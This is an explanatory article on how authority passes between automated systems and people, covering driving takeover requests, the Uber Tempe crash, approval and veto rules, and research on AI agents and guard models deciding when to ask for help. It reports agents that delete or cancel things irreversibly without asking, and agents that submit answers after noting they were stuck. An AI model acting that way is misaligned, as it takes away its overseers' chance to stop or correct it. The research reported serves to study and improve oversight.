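# Who holds authority between AI uncertainty and human takeover

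## What happens between an AI's doubt and a person's response

Automated systems now drive cars, fly aircraft for most of a journey and do office work on computers, and all of them eventually meet situations they cannot handle reliably. Many designers deal with this by having the system signal that it has reached a limit, so that a person can take over the task or approve the next step. But people need time to respond, and they may respond badly or not at all, so the designer has to decide what the machine does in the meantime. The right to decide which action goes ahead, whether built into a system or given by a rule, is usually called authority. Engineers have argued since the 1970s about how much authority a machine should have.

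### A car at roadworks, and a database

Suppose an automated system is steering a car and controlling its speed at 100 km/h on a motorway while the driver reads email on the dashboard screen. Three hundred metres ahead, a road crew has closed a lane with cones and painted temporary yellow lines across the white ones. The software cannot work out which lines to follow.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems of this kind, and it lists road construction among the "unplanned events" that require a transition demand. That is the regulation's name for a takeover request, a signal from the system asking the driver to take control. From there the handover runs like this:

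| Point | What happens | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | The software detects two sets of lines and cannot choose between them | The car drives. The driver may override it but has no reason to |
| Takeover request | The car sounds an alarm and shuts off the email | The car still drives. The driver may take over, after looking up and making sense of the road |
| First human input | The driver turns the wheel or brakes | Both, with priority for the driver's input |
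| Stable human control | The driver has understood the road and holds the car in the open lane | The driver |
| No response | The car slows to a stop by itself | The car, though the driver may still step in |

The regulation gives the driver the right to override the system at any time, but the driver is not always able to use that right.

A driver's first input can also come some time before stable control. A startled driver may grab the wheel at once and still not know which lane is open. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a survey of 129 experiments on takeover time, but researchers usually measure that time only up to the first deliberate input. A short takeover time therefore doesn't prove that the driver was ready to drive.

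Meanwhile the car covers about 28 metres every second and will reach the cones in just under eleven seconds. This is the time budget, the period between the request and the moment when the system can no longer cope. The driver cannot use all of it, because the car needs about 130 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. It must therefore start braking some 170 metres after the alarm, which leaves the driver roughly six seconds to respond. Braking harder would give the driver longer but leave the traffic behind less time to react. The regulation also provides for an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not avoid it.

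Suppose an engineer has told a software agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer, to clear out old test data. The agent finds a database that looks abandoned, but a few recent entries suggest somebody may still be using it. It stops at an approval gate, where it must wait until a person or another checker allows the action, and asks the engineer, who is at lunch, for permission to delete the database.

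Here the agent can wait, because in an hour the database will still be there and can still be deleted. Waiting can cause problems if the disk is filling up or a customer needs the clean-up finished, but often it does little harm. A car travelling at 100 km/h cannot pause in the same way, since even stopping is a manoeuvre and may leave the car standing in a live lane.

When waiting does little harm, designers can have agents ask before acting, but they still have reason to keep those requests rare. In *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) accept that an operator who monitors every action provides the most safety but can do nothing else. They propose that the agent request permission only for critical actions, meaning potentially harmful ones. The drawback is that the operator will be busy with something else when the request arrives, much as the driver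 was.

Some systems act without first asking for approval. *Human intervention and review*, a help page from Magical, which sells software agents, describes a setting in which the agent acts at once and a person reviews the decision within a set period. The company's test for using it is whether catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough. It might be for a database with a good backup, but without one, the review would identify the lost data without being able to restore it.

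### Responsible, but not able to act

"The driver is in control" can mean that the driver is steering, is allowed to steer, is able to steer, or will be blamed if the car hits something. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish between these four meanings.

Control means influencing events through a loop of perceiving the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. Ability means having the skill, time, tools and information to do this. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do. It consists of the right to control the task and the right to change who controls it, and a machine can have the first with little of the second. Responsibility is both a duty assigned beforehand and a judgement made afterwards. Any responsibility on the machine's side belongs to the people and companies behind the machine.

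A consistent design makes no one responsible for more than they have the authority to decide, and gives no one authority over more than they can handle.

Two seconds after the alarm, the driver at the roadworks fails this test. The driver has the authority, because turning the wheel overrides the car, and also has the responsibility if the law makes the driver answer for everything that follows the alarm. But the driver lacks the ability, having only just looked up from the screen, and the right to steer doesn't help the driver work out which lines to follow. An engineer who gets a deletion request on a phone that contains only the database's name is in much the same position.

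Engineers sometimes build in the mismatch knowingly. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, the car could take full control in an emergency that left the driver no time to react, yet the driver could still override it. The engineers accepted this inconsistency because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

Things can also go wrong when a person's belief about who has control doesn't match the machine's state. If the software has handed over and the driver believes the car is still driving, nobody steers. The reverse case, where both are steering, mostly irritates drivers and is easier to fix.

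The question of responsibility came up again in June 2026, when a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving. Read literally, this includes the seconds after the alarm, because the system is still driving then, and the driver would become responsible only on taking control.

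### Who watches and who steps in

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished two ways for a person and a machine to divide control. In traded control, they take turns controlling a task. The car at the roadworks works this way, and so does automatic emergency braking, which takes over the brakes from the driver without a request. In blended control, both act on the same task at the same time, as when a motor adds force to a steering wheel that the driver is also turning. Much of the literature calls this shared control, but *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) reserves that name for tasks that either party could perform alone under ideal circumstances.

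The engineering society SAE International also has a standard set of automation levels for cars. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who must watch the road and who must step in when the system reaches its limits.

- At Level 2 the driver does both. The car steers and controls its speed, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an industry guide, has the driver monitoring the road and ready to take control at any time.
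- At Level 3 the system watches, and the driver must stay available to take over on request, as the US road-safety regulator puts it in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*.
- At Level 4 the system does both within a limited service area, and it does not need a human driver.

The car at the roadworks is a Level 3 car. Handover is awkward at this level because the driver may stop watching the road but is still the first fallback, and the automatic stop is the second. A Level 2 driver should already have seen the cones, while a Level 4 car has to deal with them without relying on a driver.

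### What silence means

The driving levels do not cover a machine that has a particular action ready and is waiting for an answer. An older scale does. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten steps, from a person who does everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the person. Three steps in the middle matter most here, and they are easiest to compare in the simplified version that Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces. Suppose that the agent reaches the database at 12:00 and the engineer is away until 13:00:

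| Step | Rule | The database |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | Still there at 13:00 |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Gone at 12:10, if the limit is ten minutes |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person | Gone at 12:00, with a message waiting |

The engineer was at lunch in all three cases and did not reply. The designer had decided in advance that silence would mean no under the approval rule and yes under the veto rule. At step 7 it meant nothing, because the agent never asked the question. In none of these cases does silence show what the engineer thinks about the database. An engineer who believes that the agent runs on approval when it runs on veto will come back from lunch to find that it has gone ahead.

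The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" roughly match approval and veto. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* says that a system with a human in the loop does what a person tells it to, while a human on the loop oversees the system and may override it. The essay adds a third arrangement, in which the system consults a person only very rarely and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

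According to Inagaki, the person stops being the final authority at step 6. A strict reading of human-centred automation, the principle that a person must always have the last word, therefore rules out step 6 and above. He doubts that this is always right, and a system for combat aircraft shows why. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the escape itself. A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot approve the escape, so the aircraft would crash if the computer had to wait for approval.

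Inagaki also draws on the engineer William Rouse, who pointed out that people have the least attention to spare for an aid when they need it most. Anyone with time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the job without it. The Aegis combat system for warships has one mode in which a person must press the fire button and another in which the ship defends itself without anyone's approval, because an operator might not finish the necessary actions in time.

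Inagaki and two colleagues simulated the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant and compared steps 5 (approval), 6 (veto) and 7 (acting first and informing afterwards). Step 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the tasks, and step 7 gave the best result for mental workload. The operators were simulated too, so the study doesn't show whether a real operator would spot a wrong action in time to veto it.

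Critics of autonomous weapons think that operators often would not question the computer. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), rejects giving operators only a short period to veto an attack, because this leaves no room for doubt. It would also reinforce automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and disregard contrary information. ICRAC also objects to having a person merely approve a target that the computer has picked. It cites an experiment by the researcher Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators working this way became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Even when a system treats an operator's silence as a refusal, then, the operator's approval can be a poor safeguard.

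Much depends on how long the veto period lasts. Treaty law also treats silence as consent. After receiving a draft regulation on automated driving systems in July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified countries that the text would count as adopted unless enough of them objected within six months. That is enough time for a transport ministry to read a draft, but an engineer who is at lunch with their phone put away could miss a ten-minute veto period entirely.

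The car's alarm signals the driver to take over the whole task, which makes it slightly different from a yes-or-no request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car keeps control and slows to a stop. This is formally a veto rule, because the car stops unless the driver steps in. Hardly anyone would want an approval rule here, since a car that needed a sleeping driver's permission to stop would drive into the cones.

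## How a system decides to ask for help

The car at the roadworks sounded its alarm because its software could not choose between two sets of lane markings. A system may also ask for help because it is approaching a limit its designers set in advance, or because a part has broken. Those two conditions are fairly easy to detect, but uncertainty about what the system is seeing or what it should do next is much harder to measure.

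### Known limits, faults and doubt

In 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, with a paid operator in the driver's seat. After one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report describes when the cars called on the operator.

The cars could drive themselves only on routes that Uber had mapped. When a car was about to leave the mapped area, it sounded an alert before giving up control, and if the operator did nothing it sounded another and gradually slowed down. Designers can give early notice of a limit like this because the edge of a map is fixed. But a fault, such as a sensor error or a problem with recording data, could make the system disengage suddenly, and the alert came only at that moment.

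Software can look up where its map ends, and it can usually detect a dead sensor because the data stops. Misclassifications are harder to detect because a program that mistakes a person for a car outputs "car" just as it would for a real car, possibly with high confidence. The system has to estimate how likely it is to be mistaken, often using the same model that made the mistake.

If that estimate is too low, the system fails silently, meaning that it is wrong and doesn't ask for help. The agent in the database example might overlook the recent entries, conclude that nobody uses the database and delete it without stopping. The engineer would still have had the authority to refuse the deletion, but no chance to do so.

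### Calibrating doubt on past cases

The simplest rule is for the system to ask for help when its estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. But a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to how often it is right, so a threshold that looks cautious may still let many mistakes through.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the cut-off from past cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a robot planner called KnowNo, which uses a language model to turn an instruction into the robot's next step. An instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" can be ambiguous, because there may be both a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

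KnowNo first has the model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds an option E for anything not listed. It then asks the model which option is right and reads the probability the model gives each letter. It checks how reliable those probabilities are by comparing them with past cases in which a person marked the right answer.

Suppose a designer has nine past cases and will accept a failure one time in five. In those cases the model gave the right answer probabilities of 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.72, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.12. KnowNo scores each case as one minus that probability. With N past cases and a tolerated failure rate ε, the cut-off is the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up and counting from the lowest. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the eighth score is 0.70, so KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If exactly one option is left,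 the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks for help.

For a user who wants the plastic bowl heated, the rule could work out in these ways:

| Probability of plastic bowl | Probability of metal bowl | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.09 | Plastic | Heats the right bowl |
| 0.52 | 0.38 | Both | Asks which bowl |
| 0.28 | 0.27 | None | Asks for help |
| 0.09 | 0.85 | Metal | Puts metal in the microwave |

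The rule works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to rank in any of the ten places among the old scores. That score therefore has at least an eight in ten chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the rule keeps the right option.

The guarantee allows for failures like the metal bowl in the microwave, where the robot makes a mistake without asking for help. The right option may be missing from the robot's list in up to one case in five, and if only one wrong option remains, the robot doesn't ask. A designer can set a lower failure rate, but then the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

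Nine cases would be far too few in practice, because an unlucky set could put the cut-off far from the right value. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took them 1.5 to 4 hours to label. They also made the calculation stricter so that, with 99% probability, the 400 cases they drew would give a cut-off that achieved the promised success rate.

Plans with several steps need another adjustment because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent cases. KnowNo treats the whole plan as one case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave to the right answer at any step. A cut-off set this way can apply at every step and still cover the plan as a whole.

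The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so a robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no such assurance in a workshop. The person must also answer correctly when asked, the text given to the model must describe the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it selects. The robot did not always meet this last condition in the kitchen trials, where it had the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

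The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for KnowNo to meet its target, however. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. KnowNo still met its target with GPT-3.5, but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the Google model that Ren and colleagues mainly used.

KnowNo also asked for help often in another test, where a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It had the right plan in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it never asked, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them. KnowNo asked 10 to 24% less than the simpler methods in the comparison, but it could rarely be left to work alone.

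*LEASH* (2026) also sets cut-offs from past cases, but it fixes the number of requests instead of the failure rate. In this system, a weaker AI agent hands difficult computer tasks to a stronger one. The system checks for difficulty before the task begins and again while the agent is working. If 30% of tasks may be handed over in total and the first check hands over 10%, the later check covers the remaining 90% and should hand over (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 22%, of those. The later cut-off is based on the highest uncertainty reached in each past task, because one highly uncertain step is enough to trigger a handover. Fixing the number of requests keeps the workload predictable, but it does not guarantee a limit on how many mistakes get through.

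### Asking early or late

An early request gives the person more time to respond, but the system has less evidence that help is needed. A shape at the roadside 100 metres ahead may be a bin or a pedestrian about to step out. If the car raises an alarm for every such shape, most alarms will be false, but if it waits until the shape is in the lane, the driver may have no time to react.

The main drawback of a software agent asking for help early is that it takes up the person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask? (2026)* considers one person who helps several agents at once. If an agent asks early, the person can answer while it works on other parts of its task. But the agent might have found the answer by itself, and its question may delay another agent that needs a person. One compromise is for the agent to ask, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the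 person gets to it. A car can't withdraw an alarm as easily, because the driver may already have grabbed the wheel.

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms too. Their software might brake hard for a hazard that wasn't there, and being hit from behind was already the most common type of crash for their test cars, accounting for 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents. By the time of the fatal crash, the fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so one needless emergency stop in every hundred trips would have meant about 500 such stops.

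The engineers responded by adding a delay they called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no alert that the delay had begun. If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked hard only when doing so could still prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and started to slow gradually.

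### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018 one of the cars was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when a woman began to walk across the road ahead of it, pushing a bicycle. There was no crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's own data to work out what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her, with no path predicted into the car's way |
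| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treats her as a new, stationary object |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Predicts that she is stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treats her as stationary again |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Can no longer steer around her, and the one-second delay begins |
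| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. She died at the scene.

The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross the vehicle's path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system's checks for broken parts reported no sensor or system fault during the trip.

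Yet the data showed that the classification was uncertain. By 4.2 seconds before impact, it had changed from vehicle to unknown object and back. A rule that counted such changes could have alerted the operator then, though it would probably have gone off for many harmless objects as well. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the car gave no warning because its software had misjudged the situation. The software then detected the emergency, but the car stayed silent for another second because the engineers had chosen not to have it alert the operator.

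The operator could have taken control at any moment by steering, braking or pressing a red knob. Uber's procedures told her to watch the road, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

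The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to make up for that lost time. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had needed three seconds to take control when the system signalled that it was disengaging.

The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system switched on. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the automatic braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The results suggest that the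 car could have responded in time, but the operator's earlier three-second takeover makes it doubtful that a 2.5-second warning alone would have been enough.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving and changed its own software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. Uber also let the software brake up to its maximum limit when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it, and put a second operator back in the car.

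### Execute, ask or refuse

A software agent can usually wait a second or two before each action, long enough for a separate model to check the action. Many such guard models sort actions into safe and unsafe, so a harmful action gets the same label as one that merely needs the user's confirmation. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a small guard model to choose between executing the action, asking the user and refusing.

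The guard receives the user's task, the steps so far, the proposed action and any stored notes on the user's preferences. Chen and colleagues labelled its training examples using fourteen triggers. Four, such as only reading a record, lead to execution, and five, such as sending internal data to an outsider, lead to refusal. The five that lead to asking are a missing detail, unclear authority, an irreversible action with a large effect, more than one possible target, and conditions that nobody has checked. Deleting the half-abandoned database would meet at least two of these five.

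At each step the guard assigns a probability to executing the action, asking for help and refusing. If refusing is the most probable, the guard stops the action. Otherwise it divides the probability of executing by the combined probability of executing and asking, and lets the action run if the result reaches a threshold set by the operator. With probabilities of 0.60 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.10 for refusing, the result is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager, where the guard would ask, and 0.38 for a ticketing system, where the action would run.

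Across 1,436 test steps, Safety Sentry made the right choice 91.02% of the time. It asked in 5.05% of the cases where it should have executed, and executed in 4.96% of the cases where it should have asked. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.70%, but it had not been trained on the labelling scheme. Results on an email service that Safety Sentry had never seen are probably a better guide to how it would do in a new workplace. There the gap narrowed to 85.35% against 80.81%, and Safety Sentry's rate of needless questions rose to 16.49%.

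The check adds 1.57 seconds to the 3.75 seconds the agent needs for each step. This added delay hardly matters for office work, but it is longer than the emergency in Tempe lasted after the software detected it.

An error rate of 5% also adds up over a long task. If ten steps each call for a question and the errors are independent, the chance that the guard misses at least one is about 40%. KnowNo's calibration covers a whole plan for this reason, while Safety Sentry's figures describe single steps and come with no guarantee. The guard also relies on up-to-date notes about the user. On a set of 100 cases that depended on those notes, its accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the notes were conflicting or outdated.

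### Testing whether agents ask

Many agents have no separate guard and must decide for themselves when to ask for help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and hid or made unclear 1,131 essential details, a few in each task. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. The agents could not find the missing details by searching, but they could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a detail only if asked about it specifically.

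Each model had three attempts at a task. The table gives the share of tasks that it solved at least once, first with every detail supplied and then when it had to ask:

| Model | Database tasks, full details | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, full details | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
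| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These pass rates are a strict measure, because an agent had to uncover every hidden detail to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four details would find all four only 13% of the time. The share of details found is a fairer measure, but it was still low. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61.2% of them on the database tasks and 34.6% on the programming tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex found 14.0% and 23.5%.

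An agent that asked about everything would find more details but wear out the colleague. Trinh and colleagues therefore also scored the agents on Ask-F1, which combines recall (the share of details found) with precision (the share of questions that were relevant). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that finds 80% of the details by asking fifty questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. The best score on the database tasks was 57.5%.

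When the GPT models failed, they were mostly working from a wrong belief and rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude noticed more often, and in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and practice on database tasks also helped it with programming.

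*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested for the opposite risk, that an agent holds back when it should proceed. It used 263 pairs of tasks, in which one version was ready to carry out and the other contained a single flaw, such as two records that gave different dates for the same document. To pass a pair, an agent had to complete the sound version and either refuse or ask about the flawed one. Random choices would pass at most a quarter of the pairs, and the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1% of the flawed ones.

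Some of the flaws became apparent only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the information that should have stopped it. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, by which point asking a question could not recover the original seat.

Newer models ask more questions, though not always about information they are missing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users gave computer-operating agents instructions that left out some of what they wanted. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked a total of 609 questions, of which only 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% something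 the user had already said.

Even a relevant question did not always help. On the information tasks, agents asked about a missing requirement 33 times but then met it in only 10 cases. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed.

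## How quickly and how well people take over

The driver at the roadworks had roughly six seconds to respond before the car had to start braking. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly people can leave what they are doing, look up, work out what is wrong and act. Researchers have timed this in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators. Fewer have measured how long people take to drive well again, which may be closer to half a minute than to a few seconds.

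### Timing a takeover

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the software drives along a motorway. The volunteer reads, watches a video or plays a game until an alarm sounds and a hazard appears, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane. Sensors on the wheel and pedals record when the volunteer steers or brakes.

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input. Before that, the driver has to look from the screen to the road and move their hands to the wheel, and researchers can time each of these steps separately. Many laboratories count an input as deliberate once the driver turns the steering wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal through 10% of its travel, so resting a hand on the wheel does not count. Others accept any input, or the press of a button that switches the automation off.

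*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Most of the experiments tested several conditions, which gave 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. People took 0.87 seconds on average in an experiment where they only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and nearly 20 seconds in one that gave them a 60-second countdown.

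### What makes people faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of this variation in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as with and without a phone in the driver's hand. Everything else stayed the same, so the phone probably caused any difference, but each comparison drew on 17 experiments at most. They then looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which used far more data but mixed experiments that differed in many ways. Finally, they fitted a statistical model to the same 520 averages, with a separate baseline takeover time for each experiment.

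The table shows the first and third of these. The model's baseline is a driver in an urgent situation at Level 3 who is looking at a screen but holding nothing, hears an alarm and has no other traffic to consider. The model predicts that this driver will take over in 2.15 seconds on average.

| Change | Difference within experiments | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Much time available instead of little | +1.35 s | 2.15 s rises to 3.43 s |
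| Holding a device | +1.33 s | 2.15 s rises to 2.71 s |
| Looking at a screen or page, hands free | +0.29 s | 1.95 s rises to 2.15 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | 2.15 s rises to 2.58 s |
| Audible alarm instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s | 2.66 s falls to 2.15 s |
| Vibrating alarm | −1.41 s against a purely visual one | 2.15 s falls to 1.80 s when added to sound |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not in the model |

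The two methods agree on the direction of every effect they both cover, but not always on its size. The figures for traffic and for the types of alarm within experiments are the least reliable because they come from five experiments or fewer.

The model works with logarithms, so its effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies the takeover time by about 1.26, having traffic to consider by 1.20, and having a moderate amount of time instead of very little by 1.28. The driver at the roadworks was reading email on a dashboard screen and had just under eleven seconds before the cones, which counts as a moderate amount. With a car in the next lane, the predicted takeover time is 2.15 × 1.28 × 1.20, or about 3.3 seconds. If the driver had been reading the email on a handheld phone, the prediction would be about 4.2 seconds.

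A phone slows people down partly because they have to put it somewhere. In another of Zhang's experiments, moving their arms back to the controls took drivers longer than noticing and understanding the alarm. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest that a mounted display would be safer.

The average response times are open to some doubt because many participants had practice. People responded a second faster the second time, and in 92 of the 129 experiments the same people went through several conditions, so they knew another alarm was coming. A driver whose car has not asked for help in months is more like a volunteer on the first trial, and is probably slower than the published averages suggest. Very frequent requests could also be a problem, since people who often see the same prompt may start to answer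 it without thinking.

Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may be more cautious and so take over promptly even when they have time to wait.

### Designing for slow drivers

An average takeover time is a poor basis for a time budget when it covers very different people. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, because they cannot fall below zero but some people take several times as long as others. Zhang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time in a condition and its standard deviation, which measures how widely individual times spread around the average. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to increase the differences between drivers as well.

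A rough calculation shows how much this matters at the roadworks. Suppose the average takeover time is 3.3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, which is typical of experiments with similar averages. Assume also that the times follow a log-normal distribution, as response times often do. If the car allowed only the average time, more than 40% of drivers would be too slow. If it allowed six seconds, about 4% would be. If all the drivers were holding phones, the average would rise by less than a second, but if the standard deviation grew in proportion, the share who missed the six-second limit would triple to about 12%.

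Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how much takeover times varied when nothing was urgent. Most earlier experiments had used emergencies, although many real handovers will be routine, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), describes the experiment in full. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). Every 30 to 45 seconds a recorded voice asked them to take control or give it back, and they were to do so only when they felt safe, with no deadline. While the car drove itself, they just sat in one drive and read *National Geographic* in another.

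| | Median takeover time | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other task | 4.57 s | 1.98 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading a magazine | 6.06 s | 3.18 s | 20.99 s |

The slowest response came from a driver who was not reading a magazine. Eriksson concluded that designers should provide for the whole range of drivers rather than the average or median driver.

It is harder to decide exactly how much of the range to cover. Engineers who design seats and controls commonly aim to fit 90% of people, from a small woman to a large man. Leaving out the rest is tolerable for a car seat, where they may be uncomfortable, but much less so for a takeover, where leaving out the slowest 5% would mean that one request in twenty came too late.

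Published takeover times cannot settle how much time drivers need, because they cover the least responsive drivers poorly. Participants who never responded had no takeover time to record, so they are missing from the averages. The data also don't cover people who have fallen asleep at the wheel on a real road. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe, since crashes may come from cases so extreme that an experiment with twenty or even a hundred people would never include one. However long the time budget is, some drivers will miss it, so the car will need a fallback that doesn't depend on them.

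### More time, later response

The tail is not entirely a matter of ability. Eriksson and Stanton's volunteers had no reason to hurry, and some of them probably waited because they could. The same thing happens in experiments with a deadline. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by researchers at Delft University of Technology, include a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues that tested four time budgets at 60 km/h:

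| Time budget | Average takeover time | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers given seven seconds to take over instead of three began to steer or brake almost a second later, but they still had four seconds left when they did, compared with less than one second under the shorter budget. The longer budget would look worse if judged by takeover time alone. Wu and colleagues recommended the 15-second budget.

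Drivers seem to use the extra time before their first input to check the mirrors, adjust their seating position and decide whether to brake or change lanes. Drivers with only a few seconds skip these steps. Several experiments found that they braked or steered violently, so a fast response can be a sign that the driver is in trouble.

Short time budgets make drivers look faster partly because the slow ones may be left out of the average. If the car reaches the obstacle after five seconds, a driver who needs eight crashes or fails to respond, so researchers never record an eight-second takeover time.

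For these reasons Zhang and colleagues think that a low average takeover time should not be a design target in itself. Liang and colleagues propose planning for the time left over as well, which they call the takeover buffer. In their scheme:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues took the budgets of 5 to 15 seconds recommended by earlier experiments and subtracted the takeover times to get the buffer, the time left after the driver's first input. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so on this evidence drivers need over twice as long after their first input as before it. But the buffer depends heavily on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments listed, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, and two of those eight tested only one budget. The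 researchers might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them.

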